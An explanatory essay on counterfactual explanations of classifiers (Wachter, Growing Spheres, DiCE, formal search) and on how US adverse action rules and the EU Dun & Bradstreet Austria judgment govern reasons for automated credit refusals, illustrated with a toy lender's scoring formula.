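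At first the search treated race as an ordinary number, with 0 for white and 1 for black, and returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1.0. The researchers then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer answer. The table gives the results for three distance measures, with GPA first and LSAT second.

| Student | Actual values | Euclidean, unscaled | Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | Manhattan, scaled by MAD |
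|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2, white | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3, black | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.4, 33.4, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| 4, black | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.6, 35.7, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| 5, white | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

The unscaled distance produces impossible GPAs, such as −1.6 and 8.4, because it treats a one-point change in GPA as equal to a one-point change in exam score, although exam scores vary far more. Scaling solves this problem, and the Manhattan distance leaves every GPA unchanged. The first two students already had above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals describe how much worse they could have done.

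The counterfactuals for both black students change their race to white, whichever distance the search uses. Wachter and colleagues treat this as evidence that the prediction depends on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. The black students also don't learn which exam score would have been enough without a change of race, which is probably what they would most want to know.

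Together, the answers in the last column come close to a general pattern. For a white student, the exam score that leads to an average prediction falls from 35.8 at a GPA of 2.4 to 32.4 at a GPA of 3.7, or about 2.6 exam points for each additional grade point. None of the five students could see this from their own answer alone, and even all five answers don't rule out that the network behaves differently between these five cases.

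The second test used medical data on women of Pima heritage. A similar network estimated each woman's risk of diabetes from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. The researchers looked for changes that would bring the estimate to 0.5 while keeping every variable within the range found in the training data. One woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a glucose test had been 154.3. For another, the level was 169.5, and a third would have needed particular levels of both glucose and insulin. These explanations leave out the woman's current level, so she can't tell from them whether hers is too high or too low, and she can't simply choose a different one.

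Wachter and colleagues compare these answers to the risk factors that doctors already cite, such as a body mass index above 40. But that threshold is a category-level reason that applies equally to every patient, while the search returned local reasons, with insulin figures that differ from woman to woman.

The researchers knowingly treated the variables as independent, and they defend this for one purpose, helping people check their own files for mistakes. These people need to know which entries, if wrong, would have changed the result, and a clerical error in one entry doesn't alter the others.

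### Searching with queries alone

Growing Spheres, the method Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) describe in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, needs only the classifier's predictions and the original input. It first tests thousands of random inputs from a small ball around the original. If any of them gets a different class, the program halves the ball's radius and tries again, to look for a closer one. Once the ball contains no such input, the program samples rings further and further out until it finds inputs with a different class, and keeps the closest. It then resets the changed features to their original values one at a time, starting with the smallest change, and stops when another reset would restore the original class.

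In one test, a classifier used 58 features to predict whether an article on the news site Mashable would get more than 1,400 shares. For one article that it predicted would not, the search found that changing only two features would reverse the prediction. The least-shared Mashable article that this article referred to would have needed 2,016 more shares, and a measure of this article's keyword popularity would have needed to be 913 higher. Laugel and colleagues accept that some results may be absurd as descriptions of the world, because their aim is to learn about the classifier.

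The resetting step works less well when every feature contributes a little. For the loan applicant, with scales of 20 and 5, the closest approved input by straight-line distance has an income of 48 and a debt of 14. Resetting the debt to 15 lowers the score to −0.1, so the program keeps both changes, although a larger rise in income alone could have been enough. A classifier built from decision trees changes its output only when a feature crosses a threshold, so the program can often undo many of the changes without affecting the class.

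### Several answers instead of one

A single answer may be useless to the person who receives it, for example because she cannot earn more but could pay off some debt. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several different counterfactuals, which they could collect from searches with different starting points. Mothilal and colleagues made variety part of the search itself. Their method, DiCE, short for "diverse counterfactual explanations", looks for k altered inputs c₁ to cₖ at once and minimizes

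average miss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K)

The last term rewards variety. K is a table with an entry for each pair of answers, equal to 1 / (1 + the distance between them), and det(K) is its determinant. For two answers, the determinant is 1 minus the square of the entry for that pair, so it is 0 if the answers are identical and 0.75 if they are a distance of 1 apart.

DiCE also uses a different penalty for missing the desired output. A counterfactual only has to cross the decision boundary, but a squared penalty aimed at a probability of 1 keeps pushing the input beyond it, towards larger changes than necessary. Mothilal and colleagues use a penalty that falls to zero once the output is safely past the boundary. They also need a different distance for categorical features, such as marital status. If more than half of the people in the data give the same answer to a yes-or-no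 question, its median absolute deviation is zero, so it can't be used as a divisor. DiCE counts any change of category as a distance of 1, which treats getting a university degree as no harder than any other change of category unless the user gives it a higher weight.

The researchers tested DiCE on 500 cases from data about income, loans, credit risk and bail, asking for up to ten answers per case. Nearly all of its answers were valid and distinct, while versions without the variety term increasingly returned duplicates or failures as the number of answers grew. On the loan data, the numerical features of DiCE's answers varied up to eleven times as much. Its answers were also further from the original input, since answers that spread out can't all stay close to it.

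Some of the suggested changes were impossible to make. One classifier predicted that a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a service job would earn no more than $50,000. One of the four suggestions for changing that prediction was that she be a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Another classifier would have recommended bail for a defendant if he had been white, or if the charge had been a misdemeanour instead of a felony. Mothilal and colleagues point out that such suggestions can still reveal that a classifier is biased. Users who want advice can forbid changes to chosen features or set limits, such as a maximum income of $200,000.

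They also estimated how much a reader could learn from a set of counterfactuals. A simple program was given only the original input and at most ten counterfactuals, and it assigned each new input the class of the nearest example. For inputs close to the original, it imitated the classifier about as well as LIME's linear model, which had used 5,000 samples. This suggests that the examples contain much information about the classifier, but no people took part, so it doesn't show that readers would learn as much from them.

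### Changes that are realistic, possible and lasting

Freezing a feature solves only part of the problem. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) distinguish two requirements in *Counterfactual Training*. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real members of the target class, so that a loan applicant who follows it ends up with a profile like those of people who repaid their loans. It is actionable if it stays within the limits on what can change; a person's age, for instance, can only increase. The 65-year-old married man with a master's degree may be plausible as a high earner, but he is not an actionable counterfactual for the young woman.

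Requiring plausible answers can make it harder to find any answer. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) compares DiCE with FACE, a method that moves only through regions where real records exist. On data about credit card defaults, the paper reports that DiCE found an answer in at least 99 per cent of cases for each of three classifiers, while FACE succeeded in 45 to 54 per cent. But DiCE's answers were about six times as far away as FACE's, and sometimes lay outside the region of real data. FACE's advantage in distance may be overstated if its average leaves out the cases in which it failed. The paper's own method, StEP, which directs people one step at a time, always succeeded on these data, and its paths were at most about 30 per cent longer than FACE's.

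For linear classifiers, a program can build the limits into an exact search. According to *DECE* (2020), a tool by Ustun and colleagues does this with integer programming, which finds the best combination of discrete choices. Altmeyer and colleagues instead alter the classifier. During training, their program generates counterfactuals and penalizes the classifier if these don't resemble real members of the target class. In their experiments, this made counterfactuals up to 90 per cent less implausible. It also reduced the change needed to reach a valid counterfactual without altering protected features by 19 per cent on average. A bank could use this method to train its next classifier, but not to explain a decision made by an existing one.

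Even a realistic suggestion may stop working if the lender retrains its classifier. Suppose the loan applicant raises her income from 40 to 50, but the retrained classifier subtracts 1.1 instead of 1.0. She scores −0.1, and the lender refuses her again. The smallest change is especially vulnerable to retraining because it leads exactly to the boundary. A search could aim for a score of 0.2 instead, which would require an income of 54. She would then pass under the new formula. But if the lender had changed only the weight on debt, from 0.10 to 0.12, an income of 54 would not have been enough.

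Barocas and colleagues note that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender would have to honour even after retraining its model. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) is about the related technical problem of finding counterfactuals that still work when any of several classifiers could make the decision.

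An applicant can also be rejected for making too large a change. Barocas and colleagues imagine a classifier that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more. If an applicant is told that she needs a longer employment record and waits until she has five years before reapplying, she will have missed the range in which the lender would have approved her.

### Comparing the methods

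Counterfactual methods also differ in whether they need a target prediction. Wachter's method and DiCE do, but *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) defines a counterfactual as an input with any different prediction, so its search is untargeted. The difference can matter even for loans because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, lenders also set interest rates. A borrower who would accept only a low rate learns little from the smallest change that gets her a high-rate loan.

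In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) compared the three methods on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features. They trained two classifiers on each dataset, a small neural network and an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They explained the same 3,755 predictions for both and counted a result as a success only if the classifier confirmed the change of class. For datasets with more than two classes, they ran the targeted methods once for each alternative class and kept the answer that changed the fewest features. Their own method, the formal search in the table, uses logical and mathematical solvers to prove that no smaller selection of the changed features would be enough.

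| Classifier | Method | Success rate | Features changed, mean | Features changed, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensembles | DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 | 2 |
| Tree ensembles | Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 3 |
| Tree ensembles | Wachter | 92.2% | 20.6 | 16 |
| Tree ensembles | Formal search | 100% | 2.0 | 1 |
| Neural networks | DiCE | 100% | 2.1 | 2 |
| Neural networks | Growing Spheres | 98.3% | 9.8 | 9 |
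| Neural networks | Wachter | 89.4% | 20.1 | 15 |
| Neural networks | Formal search | 100% | 2.1 | 1 |

Growing Spheres changed nearly three times as many features for the neural networks as for the trees, which is consistent with what happened to its resetting step in the loan example. Wachter's method looks worse here than in the original paper, where its answers changed only one or two features. The software probably explains part of the difference. Ignatiev and colleagues used a public library's version, which scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 instead of using the median absolute deviation, and they set the target probability to 1. Mothilal and colleagues had criticized this kind of target for causing unnecessarily large changes.

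The version of DiCE tested also differed from the original. It drew 1,000 random samples and then undid unnecessary changes, instead of following the classifier's slope. Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general ranking, because Wachter's method minimizes total distance, not the number of changed features. DiCE was also faster than their method on the tree ensembles, averaging 0.5 seconds against 2.1. The table shows that changing one or two features is usually enough to alter a decision, even when the classifier uses dozens, but it doesn't show whether anyone could make those changes.

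### Many equally close answers

Ignatiev and colleagues also counted each input's closest counterfactuals, meaning those that change the fewest features. The loan applicant's two options tie by this measure, since each changes one feature. They could list all the ties only for the tree ensembles, whose thresholds divide each feature's range into a finite number of intervals. They gave each of the 3,755 searches five minutes, and 3,327 finished. Those searches found between 1 and 17,697 equally close counterfactuals per input, with a median of 19 and a mean of about 118. The other 428 ran out of time, and many of those inputs probably have even more ties.

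The median of 19 refers to answers, which may involve fewer than 19 different features. Two answers can move the same feature to different intervals, for example an income of 50 to 60 and an income of 60 to 70. Some of the ties would therefore disappear if the program merged neighbouring intervals. Other ties involve different features, and calling any one of those features "the reason" would be an overstatement.

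Ignatiev and colleagues use an account of counterfactuals from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, in which a statement about what would have been the case is true only if it holds in all the closest alternatives. "If you had earned 50, the lender would have approved" is true by this standard. "If the lender had approved, you would have been earning more" is not, because in one of the two closest alternatives the applicant earns the same and owes less. We can say only that she would have had either a higher income or a smaller debt. The equivalent statement for the input with 17,697 ties could have 17,697 parts.

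Two changes rarely tie exactly under a scaled distance, but which one is smaller then depends on the scales. If the lender's scales were 20 for income and 10 for debt, the two changes would tie at 0.5, as would every mixture of the two. A few new customers with more varied incomes would make the income change the smaller one, even though the applicant and the formula were the same.

When several explanations are equally good, the lender can choose the one that suits it. Barocas and colleagues worry that a lender might present the change that leads to its most profitable interest rate. The lender might also report a change in income when a change of race alone would have been just as close.

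Giving applicants more answers would limit this power, but Barocas and colleagues expect lenders to resist, since enough answers would reveal the whole classifier. Two answers are enough to reveal the toy lender's classifier. An income of 50 with a debt of 15 and an income of 40 with a debt of 10 both lie on its decision boundary, and anyone who knows that the boundary is straight can draw the rest.

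## Credit refusals in the United States: the reasons a lender must give

American law entitles refused credit applicants to reasons, but the rules are much older than counterfactual searches and require something different. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, religion, age and several other characteristics. According to a court opinion reproduced by Law.co, the 1976 amendments also introduced the lender's duty to notify applicants of a refusal and give reasons. Since 2011, a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), has been responsible for Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules.

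### What the notice must contain

The law calls a refusal an "adverse action", a term that can also cover closing an account or worsening its terms. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that the regulation rules out answering that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the lender was following its internal policies. The toy lender of the previous section, whose score is 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1.0, therefore can't just tell its applicant that she scored −0.5.

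According to a CFPB circular about its sample forms (2024), these notices help to prevent and expose discrimination, and help applicants to improve their credit standing or correct a lender's mistakes. No single list of reasons is ideal for all these purposes. An applicant looking for a mistake needs to know which entries in her file counted against her, while one who wants to reapply needs to know how much would have to change.

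The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rules, helps the first person more than the second. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The notice must include a principal reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, as might happen with the age of her car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The imaginary lender that favours people with two to four years in their job could therefore write "length of employment" to someone who had just started and to someone who had stayed too long.

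The regulation does not require a specific number of reasons, but according to its commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. If a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If a lender scores applications first and an officer then reviews the borderline ones, the reasons for refusing a borderline application must come from both stages.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that use a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. Disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, which requires reasons for the decision, not the score.

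The commentary requires something close to a category-level reason in one situation. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a particular negative factor, such as a declared bankruptcy, it must disclose that factor. The toy lender refuses everyone who earns less than 20, but it does so because of its formula and not a separate rule, so its notices to them would probably just read "income".

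### Compared with whom?

For lenders that use a scoring system, the commentary describes two ways of finding the principal reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of a group:

shortfall on a factor = the group's average points − the applicant's points

The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short of a comparison group. That group can be all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. A lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either comparison.

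The toy lender's applicant earns 40 and owes 15. Suppose that applicants who barely passed earn 56 and owe 17 on average, which gives them a score of 0.1. Income adds 2.0 points to her score and 2.8 to theirs, so she falls short by 0.8. Debt takes 1.5 points off her score and 1.7 off theirs, so she is ahead on debt. In this comparison, income is the only reason for her refusal. Yet when the search in the previous section used scales of 8 for income and 10 for debt, the smallest change it found was to cut her debt by 5.

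Both answers are correct. The notice explains why those applicants got loans and she didn't, and debt can't explain that difference because they owed more than she did. The search compares her with an altered copy of herself, and lower debt would have helped her regardless of what other people owed. Lipton makes the same distinction between comparing Smith with Jones and comparing Smith with himself.

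The shortfall also doesn't show how much she needs to change. Making up all 0.8 points would take another 16 of income, but 10 would be enough, because she is only 0.5 points below the passing mark. Of the other 0.3 points, 0.1 is the amount by which the comparison group passed, and 0.2 makes up for that group's larger debts.

The reason can change with the group the applicant is compared to. The table adds a comparison with all applicants, who in this example earn 45 and owe 8 on average. It also adds "points below maximum", which McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, describe as an industry standard. This method compares the applicant's value for each factor with the value that earns the most points. Here those values are no debt and an income of 60, assuming the lender gives no extra points for a higher income.

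| Comparison | Income and debt | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on debt | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who barely passed | 56, 17 | 0.80 | None | Income |
| All applicants | 45, 8 | 0.25 | 0.70 | Debt |
| Best possible values | 60, 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | Debt |

If the lender gave points for income up to 100 instead of 60, the income shortfall in the last row would be 3.00, and income would become the first reason. The commentary explicitly allows the comparisons in the first two rows, so this lender could apparently comply by naming either income or debt first. But Regulation B prohibits it from naming a factor it never scored.

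### Two circulars and a withdrawal

These comparisons are easy to make with a scorecard, which gives each factor its own points. A neural network may have no separate points for income, because the effect of income can depend on everything else in the application. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (May 2022) states that a lender's duties are the same whatever technology it uses, even if the lender doesn't understand its own black box well enough to give accurate reasons.

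The second circular, released in September 2023, dealt with the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms. A lender may not tick the nearest reason on the list if the actual one is missing. In the CFPB's example, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because it predicted income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, rather than just "purchasing history".

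In May 2025, the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting enforcement back to what the law required. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but it does not intend to rely on the circulars while it reviews them.

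The withdrawal had a limited effect, because the circulars were statements of policy and placed no legal requirements on lenders. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, and the bureau's rules about inaccurate checklists came largely from the existing commentary. Lenders have lost some worked examples and have less reason to fear the bureau, but other federal agencies and state authorities can also enforce consumer finance laws.

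Two more changes came in 2026, but neither concerns the notices that lenders must give applicants. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) is a final rule on disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives its effective date as 21 July 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a second rule, issued on 1 May, removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report to the government about small-business loans.

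The rule on disparate impact may still make the notices less useful. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral policy disadvantages a protected group more than others without a legitimate justification. Regulation B used to recognize such claims, and its commentary warned that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged. Under the new rule, ECOA does not allow these claims, although the Supreme Court has never decided the question. An applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of her profession can still ask whether the lender used it as a deliberate substitute for sex or race. If the use of profession merely happens to exclude more women, the bureau no longer considers that a violation of ECOA.

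National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03, on complex algorithms, on 5 May 2026. The article may actually describe Circular 2022-03, which has a very similar number and description. Either way, the reported content would only restate what the regulation already requires.

### Reasons from neural networks

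A lender that uses a neural network could get its reasons by fitting a simpler surrogate model or by calculating SHAP values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline among the features. For the toy lender, SHAP with the barely approved applicants as its baseline gives −0.8 for income and +0.2 for debt, matching the first official comparison. With all applicants as the baseline, it matches the second. For a network, the values also depend on how the method handles combinations of features, so there is no simple calculation to check them against.

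McBurnett and colleagues, who all worked for the credit bureau Equifax, compared several ways of finding reasons, using real credit data. They tested Equifax's own product, NeuroDecision, a neural network with a monotonicity constraint, which means that each feature can push the score in only one direction. For instance, a larger overdue amount can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

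Their first network used 30 features to predict whether people would fall at least 120 days behind on any debt. As a stand-in for the network, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a simple additive model, to the same features. The stand-in imitated the network poorly, giving scores from 348 to 563 to people the network scored at 400. When the researchers used points below maximum to calculate the top reasons from both models, the lists differed for 95 per cent of consumers. For one person, the stand-in's main reason was her credit card use, which wasn't among the network's top four reasons. The network's main reason was her number of debts in collection.

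The 95 per cent includes lists that give the same reasons in a different order. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the key factors behind a credit score to be listed in order of importance, but the ECOA commentary doesn't require lenders to rank their principal reasons. Some of the other differences are small. In an example that the researchers present as a complete mismatch, one list includes "30 days delinquency occurrences" and the other "number of accounts 30 days delinquent". It is therefore unclear how many of the stand-in's lists would have misled anyone.

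Their second test compared a constrained network with an unconstrained one. The researchers built both from a sample of 200,000 people, using the same 56 features to predict serious arrears on car loans to high-risk borrowers. The two networks' reasons differed in content or order 99.79 per cent of the time. The unconstrained network had learned strange patterns, including a higher score for people with larger overdue amounts. McBurnett and colleagues call the resulting explanations nonsensical.

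But these are two different classifiers, so accurate explanations of them need not match. If a network rewards overdue debt, an explanation that shows this is accurate, and the fault is in the network. The researchers partly accept this when they conclude that the problem is how lenders build their models, not how they explain them. The comparison with the stand-in is better evidence against explanation methods, because the reasons in that comparison were supposed to describe the same network.

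McBurnett and colleagues also show how much SHAP depends on its baseline. Suppose an applicant scores 600, the average is 675 and the maximum is 850. Her SHAP values add up to −75 if the baseline is the average, and are probably a mixture of gains and losses. They add up to −250 if the baseline is the maximum, and in a constrained model every one of them is a loss. McBurnett and colleagues prefer the maximum and consider it difficult, if not impossible, to explain a refusal by comparison with the average. They also want explanations to use no other consumer's data. The official commentary is more permissive on both points, since its two methods compare the applicant with averages of other people.

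The monotonicity constraint turns a single refusal into a limited category-level reason, a benefit the researchers don't discuss. The toy lender is monotonic, so if it refuses someone who earns 40 and owes 15, it also refuses everyone who earns no more than 40 and owes at least 15. The same reasoning applies to a constrained network with 30 features, but only to people who are no better off on any of the 30, and there may be very few of them.

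McBurnett and colleagues go further and claim that, under the constraint, a consumer who acts on the reasons will always improve her score. This is true if only one feature changes. But if she pays off a card and closes the account, she may reduce both the number of accounts with a balance and the age of her remaining accounts, and the constraint does not guarantee that the gain from the first will outweigh the loss from the second.

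### Assumptions behind the list of reasons

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan made this kind of objection to both principal reasons and counterfactuals. They call both feature-highlighting explanations, because each draws attention to a few features and leaves out the rest. Such explanations appeal to lenders partly because they work for a model of any complexity and don't require the lender to disclose the model. Barocas and colleagues argue that these explanations are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook.

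One assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to an action the applicant can take. This fails for income, because the different ways of raising it also change other features. Another assumption is that the data can put different features on a common scale. The official comparisons avoid the arbitrary scales of a counterfactual search by measuring every factor in points, but points measure how much a factor matters to the lender, not how hard it is for the applicant to change.

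They also question the assumption that features matter only to the decision at hand. An applicant who sells her car to pay off a debt may satisfy the lender but lose a job she can't get to without the car. The remaining assumptions are that the model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in one direction, and chooses between only two outcomes. NeuroDecision's constraint addresses the direction of the response, but not retraining or loans at several interest rates.

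Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in trying to fix these problems. Reasons are supposed to respect people's autonomy by letting them decide what to do next. But to choose the most useful reasons, a lender would need to know about the applicant's job, family and plans, and would have to judge on her behalf which changes are reasonable. Without this information, the explanation may be useless to her, but to provide it she must reveal more to a company that has just turned her down.

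A lender can also choose among principal reasons, as it can among equally good counterfactuals. If the toy lender also sells debt consolidation, it has a motive to compare its applicant with everyone, because that makes debt the first reason listed. She could not detect this from the notice, which doesn't have to name the method or the comparison group.

### Models that people can read

Many of these difficulties would shrink if lenders used models that people could read from the start. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public competition to build a model of credit risk and explain it, using records of about 10,000 applicants for home equity loans, with 23 features for each. Most entrants could be expected to train a black box and explain it afterwards, but Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University refused to build one. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations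 for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the team's alternative.

The model built by Chen and colleagues has two layers. The first divides the features into groups that are easy to understand, such as those about late payments, and calculates a risk score for each group. The second takes a weighted sum of these scores and converts it into an overall probability of default. A reader can see how much each group contributed to the result and how much each feature contributed to its group's score. Chen and colleagues reported that the model was as accurate as the neural networks they compared it with.

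The team also produced rules that summarize individual predictions. Each rule lists a few conditions that the applicant meets, and the model gives the same prediction for everyone in the data who meets them. Such a rule is a stronger reason than "income" on a notice because anyone with the data can check whether it holds for other people. However, someone outside the data might meet the conditions and get a different prediction.

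Rudin later argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because if it were, it could replace the black box. When the explanation disagrees with the black box, some people get the wrong reasons and can't tell that they did. The stand-in that McBurnett and colleagues tested is an example. Their third test, on 45,000 customers of a European lender, also suggests that a lender may lose little by restricting its model. The Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model separates good borrowers from bad ones, was 0.421 for a constrained network with 30 variables and 0.424 for an unconstrained ensemble of decision trees with 80. But a constrained network is still not readable in the way the Duke model is, and results on a few sets of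 credit records don't prove that readable models will always perform as well as black boxes.

The main reply is that a notice needs only a few factors that actually counted against the applicant, and a tool applied afterwards might find these reliably even if it misses much else. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the research organization FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University, examined this using credit models that ranged from simple regressions to complex neural networks. It evaluated tools from seven technology companies, along with free ones, by checking whether the features a tool picked really drove the model's predictions and whether different tools picked the same features.

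Some of the tools reliably identified important features, even for complex models. No tool was best at everything, and the results depended on choosing a suitable tool and using it carefully. These findings support using such tools for adverse action notices, provided that the lender tests its tool on its own model. Equifax's results are consistent with this, because they concern one crude surrogate, and FinRegLab also found that tools differ in quality.

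Even a reliable tool would give the toy lender's applicants only "income" or "debt" as the reason, but anyone who could read the formula would also see which incomes rule out a loan altogether.

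## Credit scoring in the European Union: the Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria judgment

Unlike American law, which requires a list of principal reasons, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused an applicant a contract that would have cost €10 a month.

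### A good score and a refusal

An Austrian phone operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with a customer, identified as CK in the judgment, because she was not creditworthy enough according to an automated assessment. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that specializes in such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that it did not have to add to what it had already told her because of a trade secret.

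The company had told her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". That isn't enough to work out the reason for a score. Suppose age, address and sex each count for a third, and the company awards up to 100 points for each. Someone with 90, 30 and 30 points scores 50, and so does someone with 50 points for each. Neither can tell from the equal weights which factor lowered her score, or whether any did.

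In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had infringed the GDPR by failing to provide the information, or at least by failing to justify withholding it. The decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused CK's request to do so. The city considered D&B's explanation sufficient, although the company had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to help it decide exactly what D&B had to disclose.

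The expert wanted D&B to disclose the data about CK that it had used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. From the intervals, CK could also have learned something about how D&B scored other people. For example, if everyone aged 30 to 39 receives the same points for age, that part of the explanation applies to all of them.

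The information D&B had sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had led to her being turned down. The Vienna court therefore had good reason to want her to be able to check D&B's answer. In 2022 it asked the Court of Justice how detailed the information must be, whether CK must be able to verify it, and what should happen if it contained trade secrets or other people's data.

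### When a score counts as a decision

D&B had not itself refused CK anything, which could have exempted it from explaining the logic behind her score. The right to that explanation is tied to Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless a contract requires them, the law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give her own point of view and contest the decision.

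The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this loophole in December 2023, while CK's case was pending, in a judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Jean Richard de la Tour, the Advocate General who advised the Court on CK's case, repeats the test from that judgment. Calculating the probability that a person will meet payment commitments is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with that person. The agency may therefore owe the person an explanation even though its client refused the contract. The test may not be met if the client's staff treat the score as one consideration among many.

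### More than a formula

The Court of Justice held that CK can require D&B to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The judges reasoned that its purpose is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

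The Court also called this a "genuine right to an explanation", a phrase it took from the Advocate General. Scholars had long disputed whether the GDPR contained one. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Goodman and Flaxman thought it did, Wachter and others disagreed, and Selbst and Powles thought the question was misframed because the various rights together required explanation in practice. One difficulty was that the regulation mentions an "explanation" only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding by itself. The Court solved this by finding the right in the binding provision on access to information and using the recital to interpret it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) still describes a divide between scholars who see a full right to explanation and those who see a very limited "right to be informed". The limited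 version is now hard to defend for decisions covered by Article 22.

D&B can't meet its duty merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades has 941 weights. A student who received all of them could in principle reproduce her prediction, but she would be no closer to knowing what had lowered it. The Court objected to complex formulas, so one as simple as the toy lender's, 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1.0, might well be acceptable with a sentence or two of explanation.

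The Court did not adopt the list of information that the Vienna court's expert had asked for. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) nevertheless summarized the ruling as requiring companies to provide detailed information on the data and formulas, as the expert had wanted. The Advocate General thought the GDPR did not require companies to disclose their algorithms, though they could do so if they also explained them. A company whose model is too complicated to describe step by step must still find another way to make the result understandable.

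The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" may be the hardest part of the holding to satisfy. If the Vienna court establishes that CK's actual profile differed from the result D&B reported to her, D&B must explain the difference. The requirement also seems to count against explanations taken from a surrogate model. The judges didn't discuss surrogates, but a lender that takes its reasons from a surrogate that poorly approximates its model, like the one McBurnett and colleagues tested, is describing a procedure it did not apply.

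### The effect of a variation

The judgment comes closest to counterfactuals in one sentence about profiling, where the Court of Justice says that the Vienna court could, among other things, be satisfied if D&B told CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a "different result".

The Court's sentence starts from a change in the input and concerns its effect on the result, which may still be a refusal. It sounds like the proposal of Wachter and colleagues, who had recommended counterfactuals partly as a way of explaining decisions under the GDPR, but a counterfactual search starts from the desired result and looks for the closest input that produces it. The table shows some variations for the toy lender's applicant, who earns 40 and owes 15.

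| Variation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | Refused |
| Income of 45 | −0.25 | Refused |
| Income of 50 | 0 | Approved |
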